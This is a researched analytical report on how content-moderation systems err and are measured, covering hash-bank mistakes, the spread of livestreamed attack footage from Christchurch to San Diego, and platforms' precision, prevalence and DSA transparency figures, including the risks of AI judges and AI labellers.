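A matching system can correctly identify a copy and still be wrong to act on it if the reference file should never have been in the bank. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) reports such a case on YouTube. Someone uploaded videos through Vydia, a music distributor with access to Content ID, never made them public, and used them to claim several videos by the folk singer Murphy Campbell. YouTube told Campbell that she was now sharing revenue with the music's copyright owners. The songs were in the public domain, and the recordings were apparently her own. Vydia's founder said that the system requires an exact match and that someone had probably noticed that her recordings weren't registered and registered them first. Vydia later dropped the claims and banned the user. Its founder also said that only 0.02% of the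 company's more than 6 million claims had proved invalid, which is about 1,200 claims, not counting any that went unnoticed.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a similar mistake at Meta in much more detail. Meta set up the Board to review its moderation decisions. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest. It showed three officers with batons beating and kicking a person on the ground, and its caption translates as "Baton and Kick". The cartoon broke none of Meta's rules, but a reviewer mistakenly added it to a hash bank for criminal organisations.

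In January 2022, Meta's software matched the cartoon to the bank and removed it, 16 months after the user posted it. Only three people had viewed it, and nobody had reported it. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal but now cited its rule against violence and incitement as the reason. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

Meta had also removed the same image from other users' posts. They appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 (98%). In each successful appeal, a reviewer decided that the cartoon was allowed, but it stayed in the bank, so the software could keep removing it. Meta took it out only after the Board selected the case, and then reversed all the remaining removals and the penalties that came with them. The user in that case got the post back about a month after it was removed.

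Meta already had safeguards against this kind of mistake. Two reviewers had to agree before an image entered that bank. Meta also had a system to detect banked images with many successful appeals, which alerted the engineering team around the time of the removal. A month later, nobody had reviewed the entry, and Meta didn't say when it would have.

It is not clear from the 215 appeals how many posts the software removed. Meta gave the Oversight Board the total but barred it from publishing the number, saying it did not accurately reflect the matching system's quality. The Board called the effect extremely disproportionate. One case is not enough to establish how common such mistakes are, and Meta did not measure the accuracy of its banks for each policy.

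The Board asked Meta to re-examine banked items with many successful appeals, to set time limits for removing wrong entries, and to publish error rates for each policy. In Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, the company agreed to extend the first two practices gradually. Some of its teams had a "circuit breaker" that suspends an entry until someone reviews it again, if a small number of appeals succeed and they are a reasonable share of the total. Meta can also put permitted images in an "ignore" bank, which protects later copies from removal. It declined to publish the error rates because it thought figures for one part of a larger system would be misleading. That objection has some merit, since a later check may correct an earlier mistake. In the cartoon case, however, the later check was the appeal, and 210 successful appeals did not lead Meta to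 correct the bank.

Wrong entries can also spread between companies. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a database that its members use to share hashes of terrorist material. MediaNama (2019) reported that Facebook shared hashes of propaganda it had removed so that other companies, including smaller ones, could take down the same content. A platform can match an upload against a hash without having the original file, so its staff don't have to handle the material, but they also can't tell from the hash alone whether the original decision was right. The cartoon probably did not spread this way. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022), a US civil liberties group, thought it was probably in a bank that only Meta used, although it was unclear whether Meta kept its own hashes separate from GIFCT's.

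### Storing an AI judge's verdicts

An AI judge could create the same problem if a platform adds the videos it removes to a hash bank. Matching would save computing power because the judge would not have to examine every copy. In the earlier high-precision example, the judge removed 1,800 violating videos and 200 permitted ones. Suppose the platform banks all 2,000 and users upload 50 more copies of each. Matching then removes 90,000 violating copies and 10,000 permitted ones. Precision is still 90%, but the 200 original mistakes have led to 10,000 more.

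The result is worse if people share the permitted videos more widely, as they might with a popular joke or a news clip. With 500 copies of each permitted video, the bank would wrongly remove 100,000 copies, and only 47% of its removals would be correct. A precision figure based on the judge's first decisions would not show this.

Running the judge again on every copy would not necessarily help, since the same model with the same policy will probably repeat many of its mistakes. But its verdicts can change when the platform corrects the policy or replaces the model, whereas a banked verdict stays in force until someone removes it. The platform would therefore need to record which model and policy version produced each entry, so that it can find and recheck the affected entries after a change. Requiring a second AI judge to approve new entries would help only to the extent that the two judges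 make different mistakes. When an uploader wins an appeal against a match, the platform should restore the video and recheck both the banked entry and every other removal that came from it.

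## Case reports of attack footage and evasion

Before a platform can block copies of a video, someone has to find the first one. For a few notorious attacks, companies and regulators have described in detail how the first one was found. Their reports give the order of events, often to the minute, and identify the steps that failed. But nobody can use these reports to estimate how often moderation fails, because companies rarely write about streams that software stopped and cannot write about streams that nobody noticed.

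### Christchurch, March 2019

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, by Facebook vice president Rosen, gave the company's account the following week. The 17-minute broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and no one reported it during that time. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast started, 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then it had about 4,000 views, and a user of the 8chan message board had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

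The first report did not get urgent attention either. Facebook prioritized reports about live videos, but it prioritized reports about recently ended videos only if the user reported a suicide. This user had chosen a different reason, so the report went through slower procedures.

Rosen gave two reasons why Facebook's classifiers did not flag the broadcast. Facebook had the many thousands of training examples it needed for nudity and terrorist propaganda, but very few videos of this kind existed. The footage also resembled harmless material, such as live streams of video games. If the software flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers could miss a real attack among them.

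This is an extreme form of the problem of rare violations. Rosen said there were millions of live broadcasts a day. If there were two million, a system that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 20,000 false alarms a day. A system that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would produce 20, and a small team could watch them all. Its precision would still be close to zero, since weeks might pass without a real attack, but a platform could reasonably accept such low precision because missing an attack does so much harm.

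Once Facebook knew about the video, it added a hash of the original to its bank. In the first 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after users had posted them. Facebook therefore blocked about 80% of the copies it found at upload, before anyone could see them. That figure leaves out the copies Facebook never found, so it doesn't measure recall. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook’s New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* (2019) noted that the company had not disclosed how long the uploaded copies stayed up on average or how much users engaged with them.

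Facebook's matching software struggled with the Christchurch video because people had changed it in so many ways. Sonderby, in *Update on New Zealand*, reported that screen recordings were harder to detect and that Facebook had added audio matching to find them. The company identified over 800 visually distinct variants and shared them with other platforms. Its previous success against Islamic State propaganda was a poor guide. According to Rosen, a small following shares that propaganda, whereas television channels, websites and ordinary users around the world all spread the Christchurch video.

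A year later, the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, still found eight clips of the attack on Facebook, all apparently posted shortly after the shooting. Its report *Broken Promises* (2020) describes several as edited or filmed off another screen. Two were behind a graphic content warning, so Facebook's systems or reviewers had apparently recognised the violence but not that the clips showed the attack, footage of which the company's rules banned completely.

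### Buffalo, May 2022

Three years later, a gunman who had copied much of the Christchurch attacker's method killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and broadcast the attack on Twitch, a livestreaming service. According to Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), Twitch ended the stream less than two minutes after the violence began, and no more than 28 people had watched any of it. The stream had been running for over 20 minutes by then, most of it before the shooting. Ofcom lists the software, round-the-clock reviewers and user reports that Twitch relies on, but does not attribute the removal to any one of them.

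Twitch responded quickly, but the footage still spread. Someone, probably a viewer, recorded it, and copies appeared on Facebook, Twitter, TikTok, BitChute, Streamable and other services. In *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online*, the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group critical of the platforms, counted more than three million views. It also found that some links stayed on Facebook for up to nine hours and some clips stayed on Twitter for over 24 hours.

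Platforms were better prepared to work together than in 2019. After Christchurch, GIFCT, which runs the shared hash database, had created an emergency procedure for livestreamed attacks. It started the procedure about two hours after the Buffalo shooting. Over the next 25.5 hours, members added roughly 870 visually distinct items to the database (740 images and 130 videos). Some experts Ofcom interviewed thought the database and the procedure had significantly reduced the spread of such material on members' platforms since Christchurch.

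However, services outside GIFCT could not use the database. People uploaded the video to small file-sharing sites and posted links on the large platforms, and GIFCT did not hash web addresses at the time. Facebook told Ofcom that people using its services mainly spread links to the footage rather than the footage itself. Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative that alerts platforms whether or not they are members, found 105 distinct copies of the video and the attacker's manifesto on 26 platforms within five days.

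A shooting in Memphis four months later is a reason to be cautious about crediting any of these measures. The gunman streamed part of the attack on Facebook, and GIFCT started the same procedure, but the footage spread much less than Buffalo's. Ofcom concluded that the industry's response had very little to do with the difference. It thought the Buffalo video spread further because a small, dedicated group shared the attacker's ideology and promoted it. Two events are too few to settle the matter, but they show that a platform can see few copies of a video simply because few people are trying to post it.

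### Charlie Kirk, September 2025

In both the Christchurch and Buffalo attacks, all the copies came from the attacker's own broadcast. By contrast, thousands of people in the audience had smartphones when a gunman killed the US political activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025. Michigan Public's *Kirk shooting videos spread online* (2025) reports that videos of the moment he was hit appeared within minutes and quickly gained millions of views. Some played automatically in the feeds of people who had not looked for them. Banking one of these videos would not enable a platform to catch footage shot from another part of the crowd.

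GIFCT issued only an "incident advisory" for the Kirk shooting, according to its *Incident Response Activity*. Its current procedure for sharing hashes during an attack covers footage made by the attacker or an accomplice, and the Kirk videos were filmed by bystanders.

The platforms also had different rules. Fox Business' *Social media giants scramble to control Charlie Kirk assassination videos* reports that Reddit was removing the videos and banning re-uploads, while Meta put warning labels on them and restricted them to adults. YouTube removed some graphic clips that lacked context and age-restricted others, as Fortune (2025) also reported. TikTok banned gory footage, but KEYT noted that videos shot from a distance might stay up.

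A missing warning label was therefore a failure on Instagram, even though the video was allowed. Deccan Herald's *Videos of Charlie Kirk’s shooting spread rapidly on social media* describes a New York Times search, hours after the shooting, that found labels on only some copies on Instagram and Threads. The search also found new copies arriving on YouTube every minute. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, later criticised the major platforms for applying their own labels slowly and inconsistently to footage of this killing and two others.

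Official reviewers could not agree on what should happen to the footage either. Australia's Classification Board banned a 19-second clip of the shooting the day after it happened, and X appealed. In the Classification Review Board's *Review of Classification Board’s decision to classify the film eSafety INV-2025-05224* (2025), a majority changed the rating to adults-only, while a minority would have kept the ban. The majority noted that the violence lasted two seconds, the camera was some distance away and nobody had added close-ups or slow motion. It also said a more detailed or edited version of the same event might still deserve a ban. A platform that followed this reasoning could not apply its verdict on one clip to every other video of the shooting.

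In May 2026, the same body considered 73 seconds of footage from the aftermath of a mass shooting at Bondi in Sydney. The Classification Review Board's *Decision and reasons for decision* (2026) upheld the ban, again by a majority. The lack of editing had counted in favour of the Kirk clip, but here the majority thought it made the footage more shocking. The clips also differ in other ways, since the Bondi footage has lingering, close-range shots of identifiable victims. Still, an AI judge would have to apply the same written standard to clips like these, and its testers would have no undisputed reference label to score it against.

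### San Diego, May 2026

On 18 May 2026, two gunmen killed three people at the Islamic Center of San Diego. They showed the attack on a private video call on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show*, one person on the call pointed a second phone at the screen to show it to someone on Discord, who recorded it. Another Discord user urged them to get someone to call the police, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Euronews' *US teen charged with aiding San Diego mosque shooters* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege one viewer had agreed before the attack to record and distribute the video.

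Copies later appeared on "gore" websites, which specialise in graphic violence. GIFCT started its hash-sharing procedure the next day, and members added about 110 distinct items in just under two days (GIFCT, 2026).

| | Christchurch, 2019 | Buffalo, 2022 | San Diego, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live broadcast | Public, on Facebook | Public, on Twitch | Private call on Signal |
| Live audience | Fewer than 200 views | 28 people or fewer | About three people |
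| Platform's action during the broadcast | None | Ended it within two minutes of the first violence | None |
| Distinct items shared through GIFCT | Over 800 videos | About 130 videos and 740 images | About 110 videos and images |

The live audience shrank each time, but somebody still made a recording. The figures in the last row don't measure how far the footage spread, because they count different versions rather than copies and depend on what members chose to submit.

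### How banned footage gets past the checks

After the Christchurch attack, Facebook found that a core group was repeatedly uploading edited versions of the video to defeat its detection. Many other people made matching harder without meaning to. Some filmed a television or computer screen with a phone and sent it to a friend, and websites re-cut the video to attract visitors. A fingerprint can fail in the same way for all of these copies, but people trying to evade detection can also watch which versions are removed and adapt.

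Users can also disguise the words that accompany a video, in captions, hashtags or speech. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators about this practice, often called "algospeak", such as writing "lesbian" with a dollar sign in it. The creators tried to predict how TikTok's software would read their videos, and changed words to avoid restrictions they considered unjustified while keeping the videos easy for their intended audience to find. The interviews show that a platform would penalise legitimate speakers if it treated coded spelling as a sign of guilt, because these creators had started using it in response to wrong removals. Interviews with 19 people cannot establish how common the practice is or how often it works.

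When users post links, the footage itself stays on a site the platform doesn't control. Fisher and Bradley (2025), in *Gore and Violent Extremism*, found that gore websites host thousands of videos of terrorist violence, and that most of these sites have download buttons and tools for sharing to social media. A platform that checks only the post will find a web address and perhaps a harmless caption. To judge the video, it would have to follow the link, and the site's owner could later change what is at that address. Lists of known bad addresses help, and after the Buffalo attack, GIFCT began work on adding Tech Against Terrorism's list to its database.

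Other people show the footage to report on the attack or condemn it. News channels broadcast parts of the Christchurch video, and some Facebook users shared it to denounce the attack. After the Kirk shooting, one person on X posted a clip of the shooting with a call to end violence. Facebook prohibited the Christchurch footage even in news reports and posts meant to raise awareness. Such a ban is simple to automate because the software can ignore a post's purpose, but it also removes journalism and evidence, a particularly serious loss with footage of wars.

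Recreations of attacks make it harder to tell real violence from simulated violence, which Facebook already had trouble doing in 2019. GPAHE's *Following Intervention, TikTok Removes 37 Videos Linked to White Supremacist Attacks* (2026) describes videos, including re-enactments of mass shootings in the video game BONELAB, that TikTok removed only after campaign groups reported them. A system that had learned to dismiss anything that looked like a game would miss these re-enactments. ISD's *TikTok and the mainstreaming of the True Crime Community* (2026) reports that violent content from an online fan community has reached wider audiences since its users moved from Tumblr to TikTok.

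### What a model with general knowledge might change

Matching and trained classifiers both fail on an attack without close precedent. An AI judge could apply a written rule against broadcasting a real shooting, using what it has learned about guns, injuries and frightened crowds from other material. It could also use the soundtrack and viewers' comments along with the pictures to distinguish an attack from a video game. At Christchurch, such a judge might have escalated the first user report regardless of the category the user chose, because it could have examined the video itself.

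Platforms would struggle to test this. GIFCT recorded ten incidents involving footage made by attackers between January and November 2026. If a platform tested a judge on one video from each, a judge that misses a quarter of such videos would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. Older footage is plentiful but less informative, because a model may have learned about older attacks such as Christchurch from its training data. Footage of the next attack may also look different. People in the crowd filmed the Kirk videos, and one San Diego recording shows a phone filming another phone.

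A model that can identify what is happening in a video should also work better on altered copies. It could recognise a shooting in a clip filmed off a television, even if the fingerprint no longer matched. Recognising which shooting it was is harder, because the event happened after the model's training ended. The platform would have to give the model a description or a reference clip in the first hours, when the facts are often unclear. TikTok's model for comparing pairs of videos suggests one way to do this, but the number of uploads would make it difficult. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in a day, or about 17 a second, and could not have known in advance which uploads they were.

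An AI judge has the clearest advantage over matching when the footage appears in news or condemnation, because it can consider a caption or a narrator. It could often work out the meaning of coded words from the rest of the video, though it might not know terms that users invented after its training. Neither ability helps if the platform has not decided whether a sincere condemnation may include the footage.

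A better AI judge can't help with material that the platform never examines. Facebook and Twitch could have checked the Christchurch and Buffalo broadcasts, but the San Diego gunmen used a private encrypted call. Even on a public stream, a judge can't identify a shooting before it starts. Twitch cut the Buffalo stream nearly two minutes after the first shot. A judge that cut it after ten seconds would have left much less of the killing for anyone to record. To act that fast, it would have to work without human review, and its false alarms could then cut off people filming an attack to warn others or call for help.

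## What platforms' published figures show

Case reports describe individual failures, but to find out how often moderation fails, a platform has to check a sample of its own decisions. Meta began publishing the results of such checks in December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a precision (the share of removals that were correct) of more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts average precision at the end of the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

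### How Meta estimates its precision

Meta samples items it has acted on, and people label each one as violating or permitted. Two people may label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta uses the labels to estimate the share of its actions that were correct, with a 95% confidence range. A range of 98 to 99%, for example, would mean that about 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 removals were correct.

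Meta gives no ranges for its headline figures, so it is hard to tell whether Facebook improved when its figure went from "more than 90%" to "around 91%". Instagram probably did improve, since its share of wrong removals fell from as much as 13% to about 8%. The estimate covers most enforcement actions, and Meta is still adding the rest.

The labellers also apply Meta's rules as Meta understands them, so the estimate misses any mistake that Meta's staff make consistently. Meta upheld its removal of the police cartoon when the Colombian user appealed. A labeller who read the cartoon the same way would have counted the removal as correct, and a second and third labeller would have caught the mistake only if they read the cartoon differently.

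Meta also announced that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content. That is compatible with one removal in ten being a mistake, because the 0.1% is a share of all content posted rather than of removals. People posted hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and Meta removed less than 1% of them. Even if every removal had been a mistake, Meta would have wrongly removed less than 1% of content.

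According to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram. Combined with the precision estimates, these counts imply roughly 365 million removals on Facebook and 125 million on Instagram. The 52.7 million mistakes are about 11% of those removals. If people had posted 200 billion items, the mistakes would be about 0.03% of them, which is close to a false positive rate because nearly all content is permitted. The smaller percentage is more relevant to someone about to post a video, and the larger one to someone whose video Meta has just removed.

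A short failure can barely change a quarterly average. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025. Suppose this happened on Facebook for one week, and Facebook normally made 2.8 million wrong removals a week. The bug would have added 2.8 million more and cut that week's precision from 90% to about 82%, but it would have lowered the quarter's precision by less than one percentage point. A badly worded edit to an AI judge's policy could cause a similar jump in false positives overnight, so a platform using one would need to check precision daily.

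### What the view rates measure

Precision covers only what a platform removed. To measure violations that people still saw, Meta publishes prevalence by views for each policy, while YouTube publishes a single violative view rate for nearly all its rules. Either figure can change because people post more violating content, the platform removes more of it, or labellers apply the rules differently. Facebook's prevalence for violent and graphic content changed three times within a year, and Meta gave a different explanation each time.

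| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Change | Meta's main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% of views | Up | Changes to reviewer training and workflow |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Down | Adjustments to detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Up | Real-world events |

YouTube's rate also rose in 2025, from 0.10–0.12% of views in the first quarter to 0.14–0.15% in the second, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). YouTube's software may have gotten worse at finding violations, users may have uploaded more of them, or a few violating videos may have become unusually popular before YouTube removed them.

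YouTube's rate for nearly all its rules is lower than Facebook's for violent content alone, but that doesn't mean YouTube is safer. The two companies have different rules, and scrolling past a photo in a feed differs from watching a video.

Neither rate measures recall. Two platforms could each have 0.15% of views go to violating videos, even if one receives few such videos and removes none while the other receives a great many and removes almost all of them. The first platform's recall would be zero and the second's close to 100%. A view rate is still useful to viewers because it estimates how much violating content they are likely to see, but it doesn't isolate how well the judge worked. It also leaves out wrong removals, so YouTube could take down thousands of permitted videos without much effect on its rate.

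### Why counts of removals and appeals are not error rates

Platforms published counts of removals and appeals long before they published estimates of precision. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy argues that such counts can't measure accuracy, because that requires someone to judge whether the decisions were right. Davy, of the Oxford Internet Institute, was previously a trust and safety data scientist at the design company Canva.

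Davy's example is Meta's actions against nudity and sexual activity, which roughly doubled in one quarter in late 2024 to 66.6 million. Users may have posted more violating material, Meta may have become better at finding it, or Meta may have started removing more permitted posts. Although the number of appeals stayed level, the number of successful appeals more than doubled, so Davy concludes that wrong removals rose at least somewhat. He can't say by how much, because many people never appeal and some groups appeal more readily than others.

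TikTok's removals in the EU are even harder to interpret. TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million for the first half of 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads gives a total of 112 million for the second half, about four times as many. TikTok may have removed far more, or it may have changed what it counted. Drecksler reports that the total fell to about 104 million in the first half of 2026, although TikTok had gained 9 million EU users, according to *TikTok continues to add users in EU* (Hutchinson, 2026). We can't tell from these totals whether TikTok made more or fewer mistakes.

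Reversal rates can be just as misleading, although they look more like a measure of accuracy. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the number of removals, appeals and restored posts in the EU for the first half of 2025. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| Reason for removal | Removals | Appeals | Restored after appeal | Reversal rate | Restored posts as a share of removals |
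|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 389,031 | 105,829 | 27% | 1.0% |
| All removals | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% | 3.3% |

Facebook's reversal rate was about eight times as high for cybersecurity as for hateful conduct, but it restored the same share of removals in both categories. Users appealed 21% of hateful conduct removals and under 3% of cybersecurity removals.

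If every restored post was removed by mistake and every rejected appeal was rightly rejected, the error rate for cybersecurity removals depends on the removals that users didn't appeal. It is 2.5% if all of those were correct, and 94% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. For hateful conduct, the range is 2.5% to 12%. The true rates are probably somewhere within these ranges, but the counts alone don't show which category had more mistakes.

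Even the assumption about restored posts is doubtful. Meta acknowledges that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". According to the hateful conduct page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the company also restores posts when circumstances change. Some of the appeals and restored posts in the table relate to removals from earlier periods.

Meta's precision estimates suggest that appeals leave most mistakes uncorrected. If a tenth of Facebook's removals in the EU were also wrong, restoring 3.3% of those removals would have corrected at most about a third of the errors. The comparison is rough because the estimates are worldwide and began a quarter later than the EU figures.

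Davy recounts that in 2019 independent experts commissioned by Facebook urged the company to publish precision and recall. They also wanted it to publish reversal rates, but not as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures. Davy objects that the company was already using these measures internally.

Facebook had a point, because Australia's official reviewers disagreed over the footage of the Kirk shooting, and an error rate counts one side of such a disagreement as wrong. But decisions on appeal involve the same ambiguity, and Facebook published those. A platform can also report how much of the result depends on disputed cases. Suppose two people label 1,000 removals. They agree that 860 broke the rules and 40 did not, and disagree about the other 100. Precision is then between 86% and 96%, depending on how many of those 100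 broke the rules. Meta has a third labeller settle each disagreement, which produces a single estimate but hides this range.

### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires platforms to publish "indicators of accuracy" for automated moderation. In their reports on the first half of 2025, companies gave this phrase very different meanings. Google used several indicators in a single report:

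| Google service | Indicator | What Google measured |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.10–0.12%, then 0.14–0.15% | Share of views worldwide that went to violating videos |
| Maps | 88% | Share of automated decisions that were correct, from a random sample of user contributions |
| Search | About 99% | Typical precision of software that detects webspam |
| Shopping | Under 0.05% | Share of moderation actions that Google overturned after appeals |
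| Advertising | 0.17% | Share of fully automated decisions that Google overturned after human review |

The indicator for Maps is the most informative, even though its result appears to be the worst, because reviewers looked for both wrong removals and missed violations. Google also gave a 95% confidence range of 81 to 92%. The figure for Shopping is tiny mainly because merchants and other users appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions. They won 71% of the appeals that were filed and closed in the same period.

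Meta's "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated actions that the company later reversed, was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For Facebook posts in individual EU languages, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The overall rate is lower than the rate for every language, so it must cover more than these posts. It includes Instagram, and Meta defines it as a share of "entities", which presumably include the 105 million Facebook accounts that its software closed in the EU.

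The European Commission standardised platforms' transparency reports from 1 July 2025. The new template includes accuracy, precision and recall, so platforms now publish recall figures. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first set of figures, which covers automated moderation in the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
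|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |

At first sight, TikTok's software catches almost every violation while Facebook's misses about half. We can test that reading by working out what kind of content each company must have used. Write A for accuracy, P for precision, R for recall and π for the share of the tested items that broke the rules. Missed violations make up (1 − R)π of all items, and wrong removals make up Rπ(1 − P)/P. Together they are all the errors, or 1 − A. Therefore:

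π = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

For TikTok, π comes to about 96%, so if one set of decisions produced all three figures, nearly everything in that set broke the rules. TikTok can't have obtained these figures from a random sample of uploads, because it removes only about 0.5% of videos uploaded worldwide, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

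TikTok's reported recall also equals the share of violating content that its software acted on without human review, which Social Media Today gives as 93.8%. TikTok probably entered that percentage as its recall. If so, the figure is the share of detected violations that software handled, and it leaves out violations that neither software nor people noticed.

Facebook's figures fit ordinary content much better. If 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, software with 52% recall and 96% precision catches 520 violations, misses 480 and wrongly removes about 22 permitted posts. It judges about 99.95% of the posts correctly, so Facebook could round its accuracy to 100% while missing nearly half of all violations. If Meta calculated recall in the usual way, its 52% is much more informative than TikTok's 93.8%, though people may have caught some of the violations that the software missed.

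A recall of 0.15% would mean that YouTube's software catches 15 of every 10,000 violations, which is hard to believe when automated systems first flag over 96% of the videos YouTube removes. The figure is within the range YouTube gave for its violative view rate in the second quarter of 2025, so the company probably entered that rate, or a later one like it, in the wrong field. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same decisions, because the formula gives a π of over 140%.

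The new template makes even a single company's results hard to follow over time. TikTok reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025 and an accuracy of 91.8% for the second. A change in definition is a more likely explanation than a rise in the error rate from 0.8% to 8.2%. Meta reported 97% precision for Instagram's automated systems in the EU in the second half of 2025, while its worldwide estimate for the third quarter was a little over 87%. The worldwide estimate also covers human decisions, and precision may differ between regions, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes to the gap.

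Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with 630 million statements of reasons from eight platforms in the DSA's public database. In principle, the two sources should show the same number of actions that a platform took on its own initiative to enforce its rules.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
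| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

YouTube's totals for advertisements agreed closely, so its problem was specific to users' content. Some platforms also described their automation inconsistently. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements in the database as fully automated. X marked almost all of its statements as involving no automation, yet reported acting on the same day that users posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

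The study tested whether the records were complete and consistent, not whether the moderation decisions were right. Facebook and Instagram scored well on consistency, but those scores don't measure how many permitted posts they removed. Because of the discrepancies, anyone who uses the database to compare how much platforms automate or remove may be measuring differences in record-keeping.

Platforms could solve much of this problem by publishing the counts behind their percentages: how many sampled items their systems correctly removed, wrongly removed, missed and correctly left up. They would also need to explain how they chose the sample. Outsiders could then calculate precision, recall and the false positive rate, and would see that TikTok and Facebook had tested different kinds of content. Evaluations of an AI judge need the same four counts, along with the model and policy versions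 that produced them.

### When AI models help with the measuring

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. As with Pinterest's labelling model, the AI labeller may share the enforcement model's errors, which would make the measurement circular and overstate recall.

In the earlier example of a million videos, an AI judge caught 1,800 of 2,000 violations. Suppose a second model, which also misses 10% of violations overall, labels the remaining videos. If its errors were independent of the judge's, it would find 180 of the 200 missed violations. With the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured on language tasks, it would find only about 110. The platform would then count 1,910 violations instead of 2,000 and estimate the judge's recall at 94% instead of 90%. If the judge model did the labelling itself, with the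 same instructions, it would probably find almost none of the missed violations, and estimated recall would approach 100%.

Estimates of precision have a similar weakness. If the labeller repeats half of the judge's mistakes on permitted videos, it will mark half of the wrong removals as correct, and a true precision of 90% will be measured as 95%. Meta's announcement covered only prevalence, so this is a risk for platforms in general.

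The first report after the announcement shows that Facebook's prevalence for adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits large language models with closing gaps in enforcement, but a new AI labeller that missed more violations could produce the same fall. Suppose the true rate had been 1,100 violating views per million. Measured prevalence would fall to 0.08% if better enforcement prevented 300 of those views, or if enforcement stayed the same and the labeller failed to recognise 300 of them.

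Meta's explanation may well be right. If a more lenient labeller had caused the fall, Instagram's nudity figure should probably have dropped too, and Meta did not list such a drop among the exceptions to its otherwise stable figures. But this is only weak evidence, because enforcement may have changed differently on the two apps.

Human labellers do not guarantee a stable measure either, since Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025 to changes in reviewer training. But people are less likely than a similar model to miss the same violations as the enforcement model. To find violations that the AI labeller missed, they would need to label a random sample of the items it called permitted, without seeing its verdicts. During a changeover, Meta could also have people and the AI model label the same sample for two or three quarters and publish both results, so that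 readers could tell a change in the content from a change in the labelling.

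## What happened when platforms changed how much they automated

A single quarter's figures depend on a platform's reviewers, rules and uploads as well as its software, so they cannot show how much the software contributed. A sudden change in automation, which researchers call a natural experiment, is more informative because the period before it shows roughly what would have happened otherwise. YouTube had one such change in spring 2020, and Meta had two, in October 2023 and January 2025, though in each case other things changed at the same time.

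### YouTube sends its reviewers home

In March 2020, as Covid-19 closed offices, YouTube announced that its software would start removing some videos without human review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company had far fewer people to review the millions of flagged videos they normally handle each quarter. It let the software remove more videos, knowing that some of them would not break its rules. Limiting removals to what the remaining staff could check would have kept accuracy high but left more violations online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

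The counts below come from Tubefilter, MyJoyOnline (2020) and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The percentages are calculated from those counts.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | About 260,000 | 921,000 |
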